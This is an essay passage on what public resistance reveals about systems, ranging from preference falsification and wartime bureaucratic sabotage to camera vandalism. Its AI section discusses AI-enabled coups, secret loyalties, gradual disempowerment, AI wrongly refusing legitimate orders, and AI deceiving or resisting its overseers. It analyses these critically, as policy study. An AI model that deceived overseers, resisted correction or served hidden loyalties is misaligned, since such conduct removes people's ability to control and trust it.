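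The objection is strongest against someone who lost a fair vote on the camera itself, and much weaker against someone whom nobody consulted. People elect parties and councillors, who may never have mentioned the software that an agency later buys to score welfare claims. Courts treat people equally only if people can reach them, and a claimant who does not know that a system scored her cannot challenge the score in court. The objection is also weaker against civil disobedience, in which people break a law openly to persuade the majority to change it.

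### Why silence is not consent either

The sceptics argue that resistance reveals little about what the public thinks, but much of their reasoning also counts against officials ignoring it or assuming that everyone else is content. People may stay quiet because they would gain too little by acting, because they are waiting for someone else to act, or because they couldn't bear the penalty.

The economist Timur Kuran adds that people may pretend to be content. He calls this preference falsification, and in *Now out of Never* (1991) he used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the people who carried them out. East Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments, which misled one another about how much support an uprising would have. In Kuran's model, each person has a threshold, which is the share of the population that must openly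 oppose the government before that person will join in.

Ten people might each protest only once a certain share of the group is already protesting. If those thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent, the first person protests, which makes 10 per cent, and nobody follows. If one of the two 20s is 10 instead, that person joins, which brings the total to 20 per cent and draws in the next, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Private opinion may be almost the same in both cases, but an official who counted protesters would infer near-universal support in the first and near-universal opposition in the second.

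People can also falsify their preferences in the other direction. The New Republic's review of Kuran's later book *Private Truths, Public Lies* quotes a Hungarian as saying, a year after the revolution, "Today, you can't find a Communist anywhere." Presumably some Communists were hiding their views rather than changing them. The same possibility weakens one piece of evidence that resistance is informative. Nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced the Luddites, perhaps because their neighbours sympathised, but neighbours who feared having their own frames broken would also have kept quiet.

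Kuran told Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences and that how much it troubles them varies with the setting. They may therefore tell the truth when it is safe, for example in a survey that hides their identity from the agency. The political scientist John Gaventa described a silence that such a survey might miss. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), he studied an Appalachian valley where a British-owned company held much of the land and very poor residents seldom challenged it. He argued that the powerful had won open disputes and kept other grievances from being raised, and that after repeated defeats people stopped expecting anything better, with some coming to see their situation as natural.

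Kuran describes citizens who hide what they want, but some of the people Gaventa describes may no longer have a demand to hide. This matters for judging misalignment with public values, because a claimant who has lost three appeals and now says the system is just how things are has not endorsed it on reflection. However, an observer can also use Gaventa's argument to dismiss any contentment he disagrees with. Gaventa himself compared the valley over time and looked for challenges that emerged when the company's hold weakened. Without similar evidence, officials have no reason to prefer an activist's account of what claimants would want to what the claimants themselves report.

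### Fairness and fear of punishment

Those who think resistance is informative can reply more directly to the deterrence model by drawing on Levi's idea of quasi-voluntary compliance. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) argue in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy* that governments can expect more of this compliance when people accept them as legitimate. If so, a fall in compliance can reflect a loss of trust.

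The main evidence comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which reported a telephone survey of a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents in the spring of 1984, and of 804 of them again a year later. Tyler asked how often they broke everyday laws, including speed limits, how likely they thought they were to get caught, whether they thought the behaviour wrong, and how far they felt obliged to obey the authorities. Personal morality and legitimacy had the most influence on whether people complied. Legitimacy in turn depended heavily on whether people thought the police and courts used fair procedures, which included giving them a chance to put their side, a step that automated systems often leave out.

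Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, admired the study but pointed out that other causal models might fit the same data. The results from tracking people over time most needed repeating, because they rested on the smallest samples. Only 291 people in the second round had had a substantial encounter with the police or courts. The study also relied on people to report both their attitudes and their offences, so someone who likes to seem law-abiding might have exaggerated both respect for the law and obedience to it.

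Later work broadly supports Tyler but does not refute Becker. Sunshine and Tyler (2003), in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support for Policing*, surveyed New Yorkers and compared legitimacy with the risk of punishment, police performance and the fair distribution of police services. Legitimacy again strongly influenced how people responded to the police. Waubert de Puiseau, Glöckner and Towfigh (2019), in *Integrating theories of law obedience*, tested the rival explanations together in studies of 84 and 412 people and found that, for minor crimes, the chance of detection, the size of the fine, self-control and legitimacy all mattered. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, warn that threats can weaken people's own commitment to the rules. An authority that responds to evasion with heavier penalties might therefore lose the willing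 compliance of some people.

Noncompliance is not a reliable sign of unfairness. Tyler notes in *Obeying the Law in America* that many Americans see nothing wrong with breaking parking laws or copying software, and someone can break such a rule without objecting to the authorities. Compliance does not show that a system treats people well, either. If fair procedures make people accept bad outcomes, an agency could secure obedience by holding courteous hearings while keeping a harmful formula. Hamilton suspected that this has limits, and that people who have too few potatoes will not be satisfied by the freedom to speak about them.

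Evasion can also track opinion less closely than people assume. Suppose 10 per cent of the people who think a system fair evade it, and 20 per cent of those who think it unfair do. If 30 per cent of the public think it unfair, 13 per cent will evade it, and fewer than half of the evaders will think it unfair. If the share of the public who think it unfair doubles to 60 per cent, evasion rises only to 16 per cent, a change that a slight shift in enforcement could easily hide.

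## The view that refusal is a check on power, and what AI does to that check

Refusal can limit a government even when nobody can tell what it means. A ruler who wants to collect a tax, register a population or clear a square needs clerks, police officers and soldiers to do it, and if enough of them stop work, the plan fails, whatever their reasons. People who value resistance on this ground have to show that rulers depend on people who can refuse and that this dependence does more good than harm, but they don't have to show that resisters speak for the public.

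### Why rulers need cooperation

In his sixteenth-century *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, the French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie asked where a tyrant would get enough eyes to spy on his subjects if they didn't lend him theirs. He thought subjects could bring a tyrant down without violence by ceasing to serve him. David Hume added in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that even a ruler who drives his subjects like animals has to persuade the guards who do the driving. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the political scientist Gene Sharp built a general theory of nonviolent struggle on this point. He argued that a ruler's money, skilled staff and power to punish come from people who could stop obeying.

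The strength of the check depends on how many people have to refuse. Suppose an illegal order passes through 20 officials, any one of whom could block it, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. But if the ruler can replace an official within a day, a refusal delays the order by only a day. If an order instead goes to 1,000 soldiers and fails only if 100 of them refuse, it will almost never fail when each soldier decides alone with the same 5 per cent chance. But soldiers watch each other, so Kuran's thresholds apply to them as well as to protesters, and a few open refusals can set off many more.

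A ruler who expects refusal may never give the order. Much of the check's effect would then leave no record, which makes it hard to prove. In the best-known wartime cases, the authorities did give the order, so historians can try to work out what refusal achieved.

### Carmille's punch cards

René Carmille, an army comptroller and an expert on punch cards, ran the statistical service of Vichy France, the government that collaborated with Germany after the defeat of 1940. *Justice pour René Carmille* (Lévy, 2020) describes the service as a cover for rebuilding the army. Its staff put the records of 2.5 million demobilised soldiers on punch cards. To find the soldiers' current addresses, Carmille held a census of occupations in July 1941, which he limited to the unoccupied south. By the summer of 1942 he had prepared the secret call-up of 250,000 men.

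As Vichy tightened its laws against Jews, Carmille agreed to add a question, number 11, that asked whether people were "of Jewish race". He also promised Xavier Vallat, the commissioner for Jewish affairs, that his machines would process a separate register of Jews. Lévy interprets both concessions as a decoy of the kind used by intelligence officers, which Carmille had once been. The answers to question 11 were used only to excuse a few young men from the regime's youth camps. Vallat's register came to about 110,000 forms, which Carmille's offices in Clermont-Ferrand and Limoges were supposed to encode. He told them in person to go slowly. The delay was easier to excuse because many of the people on the forms had been born abroad or in Alsace, which Germany had annexed, and so had no identity number. After three years the offices had produced only an anonymous statistical table, which was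 still unfinished when the Gestapo arrested Carmille in February 1944. He died in Dachau the following January.

To Vallat, all this must have looked like an overworked office with technical problems. He could not have learned anything about French opinion from it, and Carmille would have failed if he had. The case is an example of refusal that limits a government without communicating anything.

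It is unclear how many people Carmille saved. Popular American accounts call him the first hacker, and some say that he rigged his machines never to punch the column for question 11 and saved tens of thousands of Jews. Although Lévy openly defends Carmille and was writing in the alumni magazine of Carmille's old school, he dismisses the American legend as well as the harsh verdicts of some French critics. The police did not need Carmille's machines to arrest more than 13,000 Jews in and around Paris in July 1942. They worked mainly from a card file that the Paris police kept by hand.

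Carmille's critics also have a case. His service invented the 13-digit number that still identifies people in France, helped Vichy track changes of address, and worked with the police on a new identity card. In August 1943, Jews in the Paris area were among the first to receive the card, with the word "Juif" stamped into it. But the service's slowness also delayed the cards, and some of its staff helped forge them. Carmille had to help build the system to keep the post that allowed him to obstruct it.

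### The Amsterdam registry

A resistance group in Amsterdam forged identity cards that might satisfy a policeman in the street, but anyone who compared a forged card with the city's population register would find that it didn't match. The Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* recounts that on 27 March 1943 nine members of the group disguised themselves as police officers, overpowered the guards and set the records on fire. The register held data on more than 70,000 Jews, according to TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam*, and the occupiers could also use it to find workers for German industry and members of the resistance. The group had planned the attack so that nobody would be hurt. Firemen who knew of the plan arrived late and then used a lot of water, which ruined a few thousand more documents.

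The fire destroyed only 15 per cent of the records, but the attack also put the archive out of use for a long time, and officials in touch with the resistance used the disorder to insert false entries. An informer led the Germans to the group, and in July the Germans shot 12 people for their part in the attack.

The fire also came late, after the deportations had begun in July 1942. In *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, a study of how much the registration of Jews contributed to their murder, Tammes (2009) found that the office organising the deportations had held the registration details since October 1941. In the summer of 1942, Dutch municipalities sent it new lists with up-to-date addresses. The fire therefore probably did more for people using forged papers than for those whose names and addresses the Germans already had.

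Forgers faced a second check in The Hague, where a central inspectorate kept a receipt for every identity card, with a photograph and a signature. British aircraft destroyed the building in April 1944 at the urging of the Dutch underground, killing 59 employees. The Anne Frank House notes that some of them had been secretly tampering with the documents to defeat the checks, and that the people who had asked for the raid did not know this.

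### How often officials refused

Historians have long disagreed about how much such records mattered. Loe de Jong, who wrote the standard Dutch history of the war, called the registration of Jews one of the most disastrous measures against them, and other historians have called it a necessary step towards deportation. In the first of two tests of this view, Tammes compared 21 countries or areas that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it, and found that registration had no significant effect on the share of Jews who were murdered. Denmark had no register, and more than 90 per cent of its Jews survived, but at least 80 per cent died in every other country without full registration beforehand, except Romania. The killers in eastern Europe could find Jews without lists, because Jews often lived close together and local people pointed them out.

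Tammes then compared Dutch municipalities, which had all registered their Jewish residents under the same rules. Survival rates still varied widely and were highest in the province of Zeeland, where officials had begun making lists before the Germans told them to.

Comparing countries is the more useful test, although 21 cases are few and the countries differed in many other ways. Every Dutch municipality had a register, so something else must explain the differences between towns, and comparing them can't show what a register contributes. Tammes accepts that registration seems to explain part of the high Dutch death toll, because most Jews got a summons by post or a visit from the police, and both required an address.

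If addresses alone were not enough, the people who made the arrests mattered at least as much as the clerks. In Antwerp 65 per cent of the Jews died, compared with 37 per cent in Brussels. Two historians whom Tammes cites note that the Brussels police were more reluctant to help with the round-ups. Antwerp had also registered foreign Jews earlier, so police reluctance can't explain the whole difference, but the contrast is what one would expect if refusal limits what a government can do.

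Most officials, however, did not refuse. The Germans depended heavily on Dutch expertise. They first wanted to compile a list of Jews from the existing registers, but Jacobus Lentz, the Dutch head of the registration inspectorate, told them that tracing everyone's grandparents would take years. They ordered Jews to register themselves instead, and Lentz designed the procedure. He returned faulty forms to 324 municipalities, which corrected them promptly. Tammes found no municipality that sabotaged the registration, and in May 1941 a German official praised the Dutch authorities' loyalty and effort.

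Few officials joined the strike of February 1941, which Amsterdam workers called partly in protest at the first round-ups of Jews. Wynia's Week's *Ambtelijk verzet tegen Jodenvervolging was zeldzaam en opvallend* reports that 39 per cent of the manual workers employed by the city went on strike on 25 February, but only 7 per cent of its officials did. Department heads and directors opposed the strike.

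The German administration needed many Dutch people to carry out its orders, and it got them. This is a serious problem for the view that refusal protects people. Officials are most likely to refuse orders that threaten themselves or people like them, so a government that persecutes a minority may have no trouble finding enough staff.

### When refusal obstructs good government

Officials can also refuse to follow laws that deserve obedience. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas, Orval Faubus, sent the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a high school in Little Rock, in defiance of the federal courts. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent paratroopers to escort the students. Both Faubus and Eisenhower needed soldiers who would obey. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences because she objected to same-sex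 marriage, which the Supreme Court had just legalised. A judge jailed her for several days, and her deputies issued the licences.

Refusal protects what officials and their neighbours want, so it does not necessarily do more damage to bad governments than to good ones. A popular policy will find willing replacements for the people who refuse, as happened in Kentucky, while a widely hated one will not. In much of the American South, local officials were therefore able to hold up desegregation for years, because the white majority there supported them.

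A better reply is that one kind of mistake is harder to correct than the other. A government that loses a good policy to obstruction can usually try again, whereas people who have lost their elections and courts may have no peaceful way to get them back. It may be worth tolerating a good deal of obstruction to make that loss less likely. People who think a seizure of power is very unlikely can reasonably judge the risk differently, especially when delay harms children who are still in segregated schools. The same ambiguity arises when officials override automated recommendations today, since an override can correct an error or express a prejudice.

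### Replacing the people who could refuse

AI may remove this check. The general argument comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which observes that people keep economies, states and cultures serving human interests in two ways. They do so deliberately, through actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without intending to, because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so businesses that ignored what people want would lose their workers and customers. States likewise need taxpayers and staff.

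If machines do the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Strikers lose their leverage when an employer can run the business without them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to give its citizens a say than one funded by taxes on their wages. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that anyone plans this or that any AI system seeks power. Organisations adopt AI because their competitors do, and those that hold out fall behind. The companies that profit can then use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change. They acknowledge that past governments also did terrible things, but those governments relied on people and eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic human needs. A fully automated state might survive without meeting those needs.

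*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. Nothing in the past two years has cast doubt on that assumption. It is more doubtful that once a state no longer needs its citizens' work, it will stop serving them. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry. But Norway still needs Norwegians to be its police officers, judges and soldiers, so its example only partly tests this.

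Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster and more deliberate version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power has always needed helpers, who can refuse or reveal the plan. A head of state with an automated army, or the head of a company with the most capable AI, might not need them. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of to the law, systems built with secret loyalties, and a small group with sole access to capabilities useful for a coup.

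Refusal could stop working as a check long before AI replaces every official. Suppose a government has 10,000 officials, 2,000 of whom would carry out a plan to cancel an election. If the plan needs 5,000 people, it fails. If AI reduces that number to 1,500, the plan can go ahead with willing officials alone, even though the other 8,000 are still employed and still opposed. The number of officials a state employs would therefore be a poor measure of the danger. It would be more useful to know the minimum number of people the state needs for its most coercive tasks, and who chooses them.

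Automation also puts new people in a position to refuse, such as the engineers who maintain the models and data centre staff. But there are far fewer of them than there were clerks, and a ruler can vet and pay a few hundred people much more easily than a whole civil service. Automated systems can also record every order, which might help prove in court that a minister broke the law. But the same records would have exposed Carmille, who gave his instructions by word of mouth.

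### Making disobedience impossible

Replacing officials with AI leaves the public free to disobey, at least in principle, but AI can also reduce that freedom. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, distinguishes the means of governing, such as laws or algorithms, from how those in charge use them, such as to coerce people, nudge them or pre-empt them. Pre-empting people means stopping them from doing something, whereas a law would normally punish them afterwards. Lazar argues that computing has changed both the means and the usual ways of governing. Software now connects people in much of what they do, and it can monitor their dealings and intervene as they happen.

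Traffic rules show the difference between punishing disobedience and preventing it. A speed camera leaves the driver free to speed and pay the fine. Since 2024, new cars in the European Union have had to include a system that warns the driver about the speed limit or slows the car down, but the driver can override it. If the system slowed the car and had no override, speeding would be impossible, and the driver would no longer face Becker's trade-off between gain and punishment.

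In a city that enforced all its rules in this way, a banned protester's train ticket would not work on the day of the march, the doors of the square would stay locked, and the shop's till would refuse payment for paint and placards. No police officer would have to decide whether to arrest her. Because she could not break the ban, she could not commit civil disobedience or defend herself in court for breaking it, as many people have done to challenge unjust laws. Officials would see perfect compliance in their records, but could not tell from it whether people consented.

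No existing city works like this, and people would surely look for workarounds or attack the equipment. Preventing people from breaking a rule is also sometimes plainly good. Devices that stop a car from starting when the driver is drunk save lives, and few people would defend drunk driving as a check on government power. The danger grows with the number of rules a government can enforce this way at once, and is greatest when they cover protest, travel and payment, which people need to oppose any of the other rules.

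### AI that can refuse

Some researchers and companies want to restore this check by building refusal into AI systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the person in charge tells them to. These laws would bind the agents without giving them any rights. O'Keefe and his colleagues worry most about "AI henchmen", agents that serve a government with complete loyalty and no regard for the law.

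Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a 2026 document that sets out how the company wants them to behave, argues that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and citizens. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help with such seizures, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is supposed to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or the press can hold the powerful to account, and whether the power is used openly.

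A rule that AI must follow the law is easier to state and test than one based on legitimacy, but it fails when the law itself is unjust. Vichy law required Jews to register, so an AI that only followed the law might have quickly encoded Vallat's registration forms. An AI that judged legitimacy might have refused, but whoever trained it would have decided in advance which governments it would serve, giving a private company power over the state that voters had not granted.

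AI systems may also refuse legitimate orders by mistake. Suppose the systems in a government receive a million orders a year, ten of which are part of an illegal seizure of power. If they refuse 99 per cent of the illegal orders and only one in a thousand of the others, about ten refusals will be correct and about 1,000 will be mistakes. Officials would soon get used to overruling refusals, and might overrule the ten correct ones as well. It would help if refused orders went to a court or some other independent body, so that neither the AI nor the person who gave the order made the final decision.

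AI refusals would also be more uniform than human ones. If 20 copies of the same model replace the 20 officials in the earlier example, and all the copies make the same choice, the chance that any of them refuses falls from 64 per cent to 5 per cent. But if copies replace the 1,000 soldiers, the chance that enough of them refuse rises from almost nothing to 5 per cent. Whoever controls the model could also retrain it to obey, or switch to another model that does. Using several models from different developers would make refusals less uniform, as long as nobody could send each order to the most obedient one.

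Others put human control first. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This guards against an AI that resists correction because it has wrongly concluded that its overseers are illegitimate. The risk is that "human control" may mean control by whoever is in charge, including a general with an army of obedient machines, which is the situation that worries Davidson and his co-authors.

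The two positions overlap more than this suggests, since an AI can decline an order without resisting shutdown. Anthropic's constitution calls for both refusal and not resisting shutdown. Claude may object openly, but should not deceive or sabotage the people responsible for overseeing it. Carmille achieved what he did by pretending to cooperate, which this rule would forbid. If he had refused openly, Vichy could have replaced him with someone more willing. Forbidding AI systems to do what he did is still reasonable. One statistician who deceives his superiors can do limited harm if he misjudges them, but a widely used model that did so could mislead every office that relied on it, and nobody could trust its reports. The rule would, however, make AI refusal a weaker check than human refusal was at its best, because a ruler would always know about it and could start looking for a replacement.

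In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much power people should give AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued for keeping humans in charge but did not name Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), and Axios stood by its story.

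Amodei said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is clear enough for driving but much less clear for public administration, where governing consists largely of tasks. For example, Carmille could obstruct the task of encoding 110,000 forms only because Vichy needed people to do it.

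## Do the people who resist speak for the public? Evidence from cameras

Road cameras are a good test of whether saboteurs share the public's views. Since 2018 people have attacked them in France, London, Ontario and the United States, and in each place there are polls or votes on the cameras or on the rule they enforced. The saboteurs' views matched the majority's in some places but not in others.

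### France: most of the cameras in the country

On 1 July 2018 the French government cut the speed limit from 90 to 80 km/h on two-way roads without a central barrier, which make up most of the rural network. Many drivers thought the real purpose was to collect more fines, and some attacked speed cameras. The damage ranged from painted lenses to burnt cameras. The attacks multiplied after 17 November, when the yellow-vest movement began protesting against a rise in fuel tax. In January 2019 the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that attackers had put almost 60 per cent of the country's cameras out of action. Officials later raised the figure to about 75 per cent, or roughly 2,400 of 3,200 cameras.

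The attacks on speed cameras reached most of the country within a couple of months, so many groups must have acted separately, although by then they were probably copying each other too. It is harder to say what they were objecting to, because the yellow vests complained about the fuel tax, the new speed limit and the cost of living far from a big city, and on a country road the camera was often the only government property within reach.

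Polls in 2018 generally found a majority against the 80 km/h limit, so the saboteurs and the public seem to have agreed about the limit, but this does not show that most people approved of burning cameras. Cerema, a public research body that evaluated the change for the government, found that the share of people completely opposed to the limit fell from 40 per cent in April 2018 to 20 per cent in June 2020. A gap between a system and public values must last to count as misalignment, and at least part of this gap closed.

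In February 2019, 253 people died on the roads of mainland France, 37 more than in February 2018, and officials pointed to the wrecked cameras. But monthly deaths vary a good deal by chance. If they follow a Poisson distribution, the difference between the two months has a standard deviation of about √(253 + 216), or 22, so the increase is only 1.7 standard deviations. Even if nothing had changed, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of a rise that unusual in at least one month of the year. The month was also exceptionally warm, and warm weather brings out motorcyclists.

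In all of 2019, 3,244 people died on the roads, compared with 3,248 in 2018. The lower speed limit applied for all of 2019 but only half of 2018, so deaths would have been expected to fall, and the flat total doesn't rule out harm from the sabotage. Cerema estimated that the limit saved about 350 lives in its first 20 months. Working cameras might have saved more, but the national totals are not enough to tell.

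The government repaired or replaced the cameras. But in December 2019 a new law let France's departments, roughly like counties, restore the 90 km/h limit on roads they manage. Dozens have done so on at least some of those roads. Rural politicians had lobbied for this from the start and the yellow vests had demonstrated for months, so it is hard to say how much the sabotage contributed to the change.

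### London: a mayor who won anyway

In August 2023 the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, extended the Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) to the whole city. Anyone who drives an older, more polluting vehicle in the zone pays £12.50 a day, and cameras read number plates to identify who owes it. A builder who drives an old diesel van to work 250 days a year would pay £3,125. The Metropolitan Police recorded 987 offences against the cameras between April and October 2023, 767 of damage and 220 of theft. Some of the attackers called themselves Blade Runners.

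Thirty-three people, in a city of nearly nine million, could have committed all of the thousand offences by each attacking one camera a week. The true number of attackers may have been much higher, but the police figures do not show it, so the number of offences is not a reliable count of objectors. The figures also do not separate people who resented the charge from people who feared that the cameras would one day track everyone.

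Before the expansion, a public consultation and a poll produced opposite results. About 60 per cent of respondents to the 2022 consultation opposed the expansion. In a YouGov poll the same year, 51 per cent of Londoners favoured it and 27 per cent opposed it. Anyone could answer the consultation, so it probably attracted the people with most to lose. YouGov sampled Londoners more evenly, but the mayor's administration had commissioned the poll.

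The mayoral election of May 2024 was a better test, though Londoners were also voting on crime, housing and their view of the national government. The Conservative candidate, Susan Hall, promised to scrap the expansion on her first day. She won 33 per cent of the vote to Khan's 44 per cent. She and Reform UK's candidate, who had also campaigned against the charge, won about 36 per cent between them. If most voters had shared the saboteurs' anger, Khan would have struggled to win by 11 points.

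The saboteurs may still have spoken for part of the city. Hall won Bexley and Bromley, in the south-east, where attacks on cameras were especially common. Most people there may have wanted the cameras gone, even if most Londoners wanted them to stay. Traffic fumes from Bromley drift into other boroughs, so there is a fair case for letting the whole city decide, but outer London residents had fewer buses and trains to switch to.

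Compliance rose despite the attacks. According to Transport for London, which runs the zone, about 92 per cent of vehicles met the emission standard in June 2023, over 95 per cent in the first month of the expansion and about 97 per cent a year later. These figures come from the cameras, so they miss drivers who covered their plates. Opposition was so concentrated because more than nine in ten vehicles never owed the charge. The zone was meant to clean the air, so road deaths are not a fair measure of it. Transport for London estimated that in the first year cars and vans in outer London emitted 14 per cent less nitrogen oxides than they would have without the expansion.

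### Ontario: a minority that got its way

Toronto began issuing speed-camera tickets in July 2020, after the province passed regulations allowing cities to do so. By 2025 it had 150 cameras, most of them near schools. The city put up signs to warn drivers, and an officer reviewed the images before a notice went to the car's owner.

Between November 2024 and September 2025, someone cut down the camera on Parkside Drive, beside Toronto's High Park, seven times. These attacks could be the work of one determined person, and they did not stop enforcement there for long because the city kept replacing the camera. On a single night in September 2025, vandals cut down 16 cameras across the city.

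Doug Ford's government in Ontario banned speed cameras from 14 November 2025, although it had authorised them in 2019. Ford, the premier, had spent months calling them a "tax grab". Angus Reid Institute's *Need for speed?* (2025) reported a poll of 853 Ontarians taken about two weeks after the ban began, in which 49 per cent thought it was the wrong move, 38 per cent thought it was right and 14 per cent were not sure. In the old city of Toronto, where the Parkside camera stood, 58 per cent called it wrong and 24 per cent right. Among people who had voted for Ford's party, 60 per cent supported the ban.

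The sabotage may have helped Ford argue that people were fed up, but he had other reasons to act. His voters disliked the cameras. The Angus Reid Institute also mentions a Global News investigation that found the cameras had caught vehicles registered to his ministers more than 20 times in three years.

An earlier survey covered a different kind of resistance, which was avoiding roads with speed cameras. In March 2025 the motoring club CAA had 1,500 Ontario drivers surveyed online. CAA South Central Ontario's *CAA study finds more drivers are slowing down for speed cameras* (2025) reported that 73 per cent supported cameras in places such as school zones, and that 46 per cent avoided roads that had them. Those figures add up to 119 per cent, so at least 19 per cent of drivers must have done both. That means at least two in five of the drivers who avoided the cameras supported them in places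 such as school zones, so it would have been a large mistake for an official to treat every detour as a protest.

The evidence that the cameras slowed traffic is strong. Researchers led by SickKids, Toronto's children's hospital, studied mobile cameras in 250 school zones between 2020 and 2022. Their paper, *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones*, reported that the number of speeding vehicles fell by 45 per cent while a camera was present and returned to its old level once the city moved the camera. The pandemic also changed traffic in those years, but it is very unlikely to explain a drop that began when a camera arrived and ended when it left.

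The ban repeated that experiment on a larger scale. In June 2026 Toronto's staff reported that speeds had risen at 101 of the 104 places where they had measured them before and after. CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026) reports that the share of drivers going more than 11 km/h over the limit rose from 2 to 8.1 per cent. These results agree with the earlier study. Although the city had lost tens of millions of dollars in fines and wanted the cameras back, its staff had little room to read the data selectively when speeds had risen at almost every place they measured.

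The data on fatal collisions are inconclusive. Toronto had 25 from December 2025 to May 2026, compared with 20, 21 and 16 (an average of 19) in the same months of the three previous years. If the true rate had stayed at 19, chance alone would produce 25 or more about one time in nine. Only two of the 25 happened within 100 metres of a former camera site. Faster traffic makes crashes deadlier, and there may have been a real increase in deaths, but six months in one city is too little to detect it. Ontario's transport minister, Prabmeet Sarkaria, argues that speed bumps would work better than cameras, and 53 per cent of respondents in the Angus Reid poll chose bumps and other road redesign as a replacement for cameras.

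### The United States: cameras that issue no fines

Unlike the cameras in the other three places, Flock's plate readers don't charge drivers. Someone who wrecks one saves no money, though he may benefit if the police are looking for his car. Attacks on plate readers are therefore better evidence of sincere objection than attacks on speed cameras.

Attacks on Flock cameras are weak evidence of how many people object. Anderson found from local news reports that cameras had been vandalized in at least 36 states by August 2026. But a single incident is enough for a state to count, and Flock had over 120,000 cameras across the country, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). The attacks were also not all independent. *Leftists destroy numerous Flock cameras* (Crozier, 2026) reported that anonymous radicals had used a blog platform to coordinate attacks since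 2025, and by the summer of 2026 instructional videos were circulating on social media.

The phrase in Crozier's headline, "gouging a pig's eyes", expresses a hatred of the police that most opponents of the cameras do not seem to share. Candidates of both parties campaigned against Flock in the 2026 midterm elections. Rankin (2026) reported in *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* that both candidates for governor of Pennsylvania supported a ban. A militant who wants to abolish the police and a Republican who objects to a national database of car journeys can both want a camera removed while agreeing on very little else.

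Public opinion turned against the cameras during 2026. Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* summarises a YouGov survey of 20,000 people in which 46 per cent opposed the cameras in their communities and 38 per cent supported them. A year earlier, most respondents had supported them. News of police misuse is a more likely cause of this change than the vandalism. Officers had used the system to stalk former partners, and a Texas sheriff's office had used it to track a woman who may have had an abortion.

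Two towns then voted on the cameras. On 3 November League City, a suburb of Houston with 55 cameras, voted by 25,436 to 21,673 against letting its police keep using them, according to the unofficial results in Percival (2026), in *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*. The vote was advisory, but the council had promised to respect it. York, in Maine, approved a ban the same day. In League City 46 per cent of voters wanted to keep the cameras, so Lipton (2026), in *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box*, overstates the result there by calling the voters' verdict overwhelming. Lipton writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns against plate readers. About 47,000 people voted in League City, and many of them would have been at the polls anyway for the midterms, so the result is much harder to dismiss than a consultation or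 a crowd at a council meeting.

Flock and its opponents also disagree about how many places have dropped its cameras. By late August 2026, the campaign group Secure Justice had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August alone. The company replied that in 2026 it had gained about ten new city partnerships for every one it failed to renew. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports both figures and notes that the company did not disclose how many customers it had added. Secure Justice counted 165 losses in the first eight months of the year, so a ratio of ten to one would imply about 1,650 new partnerships, a surprisingly large number for a company with about 5,000 client communities.

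The two sides are probably counting different things. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions as well as terminations, and covers sheriffs and other institutions as well as cities. A company could well grow while the public turns against it, too, since police chiefs and councils sign the contracts and residents may not hear about them until later.

Cancellations continued through the autumn. San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026). Crow's Nest's *Two Rivers cancels Flock Safety contract* (2026), one morning's digest of surveillance news, lists cancellations in Wisconsin, Texas and Washington state.

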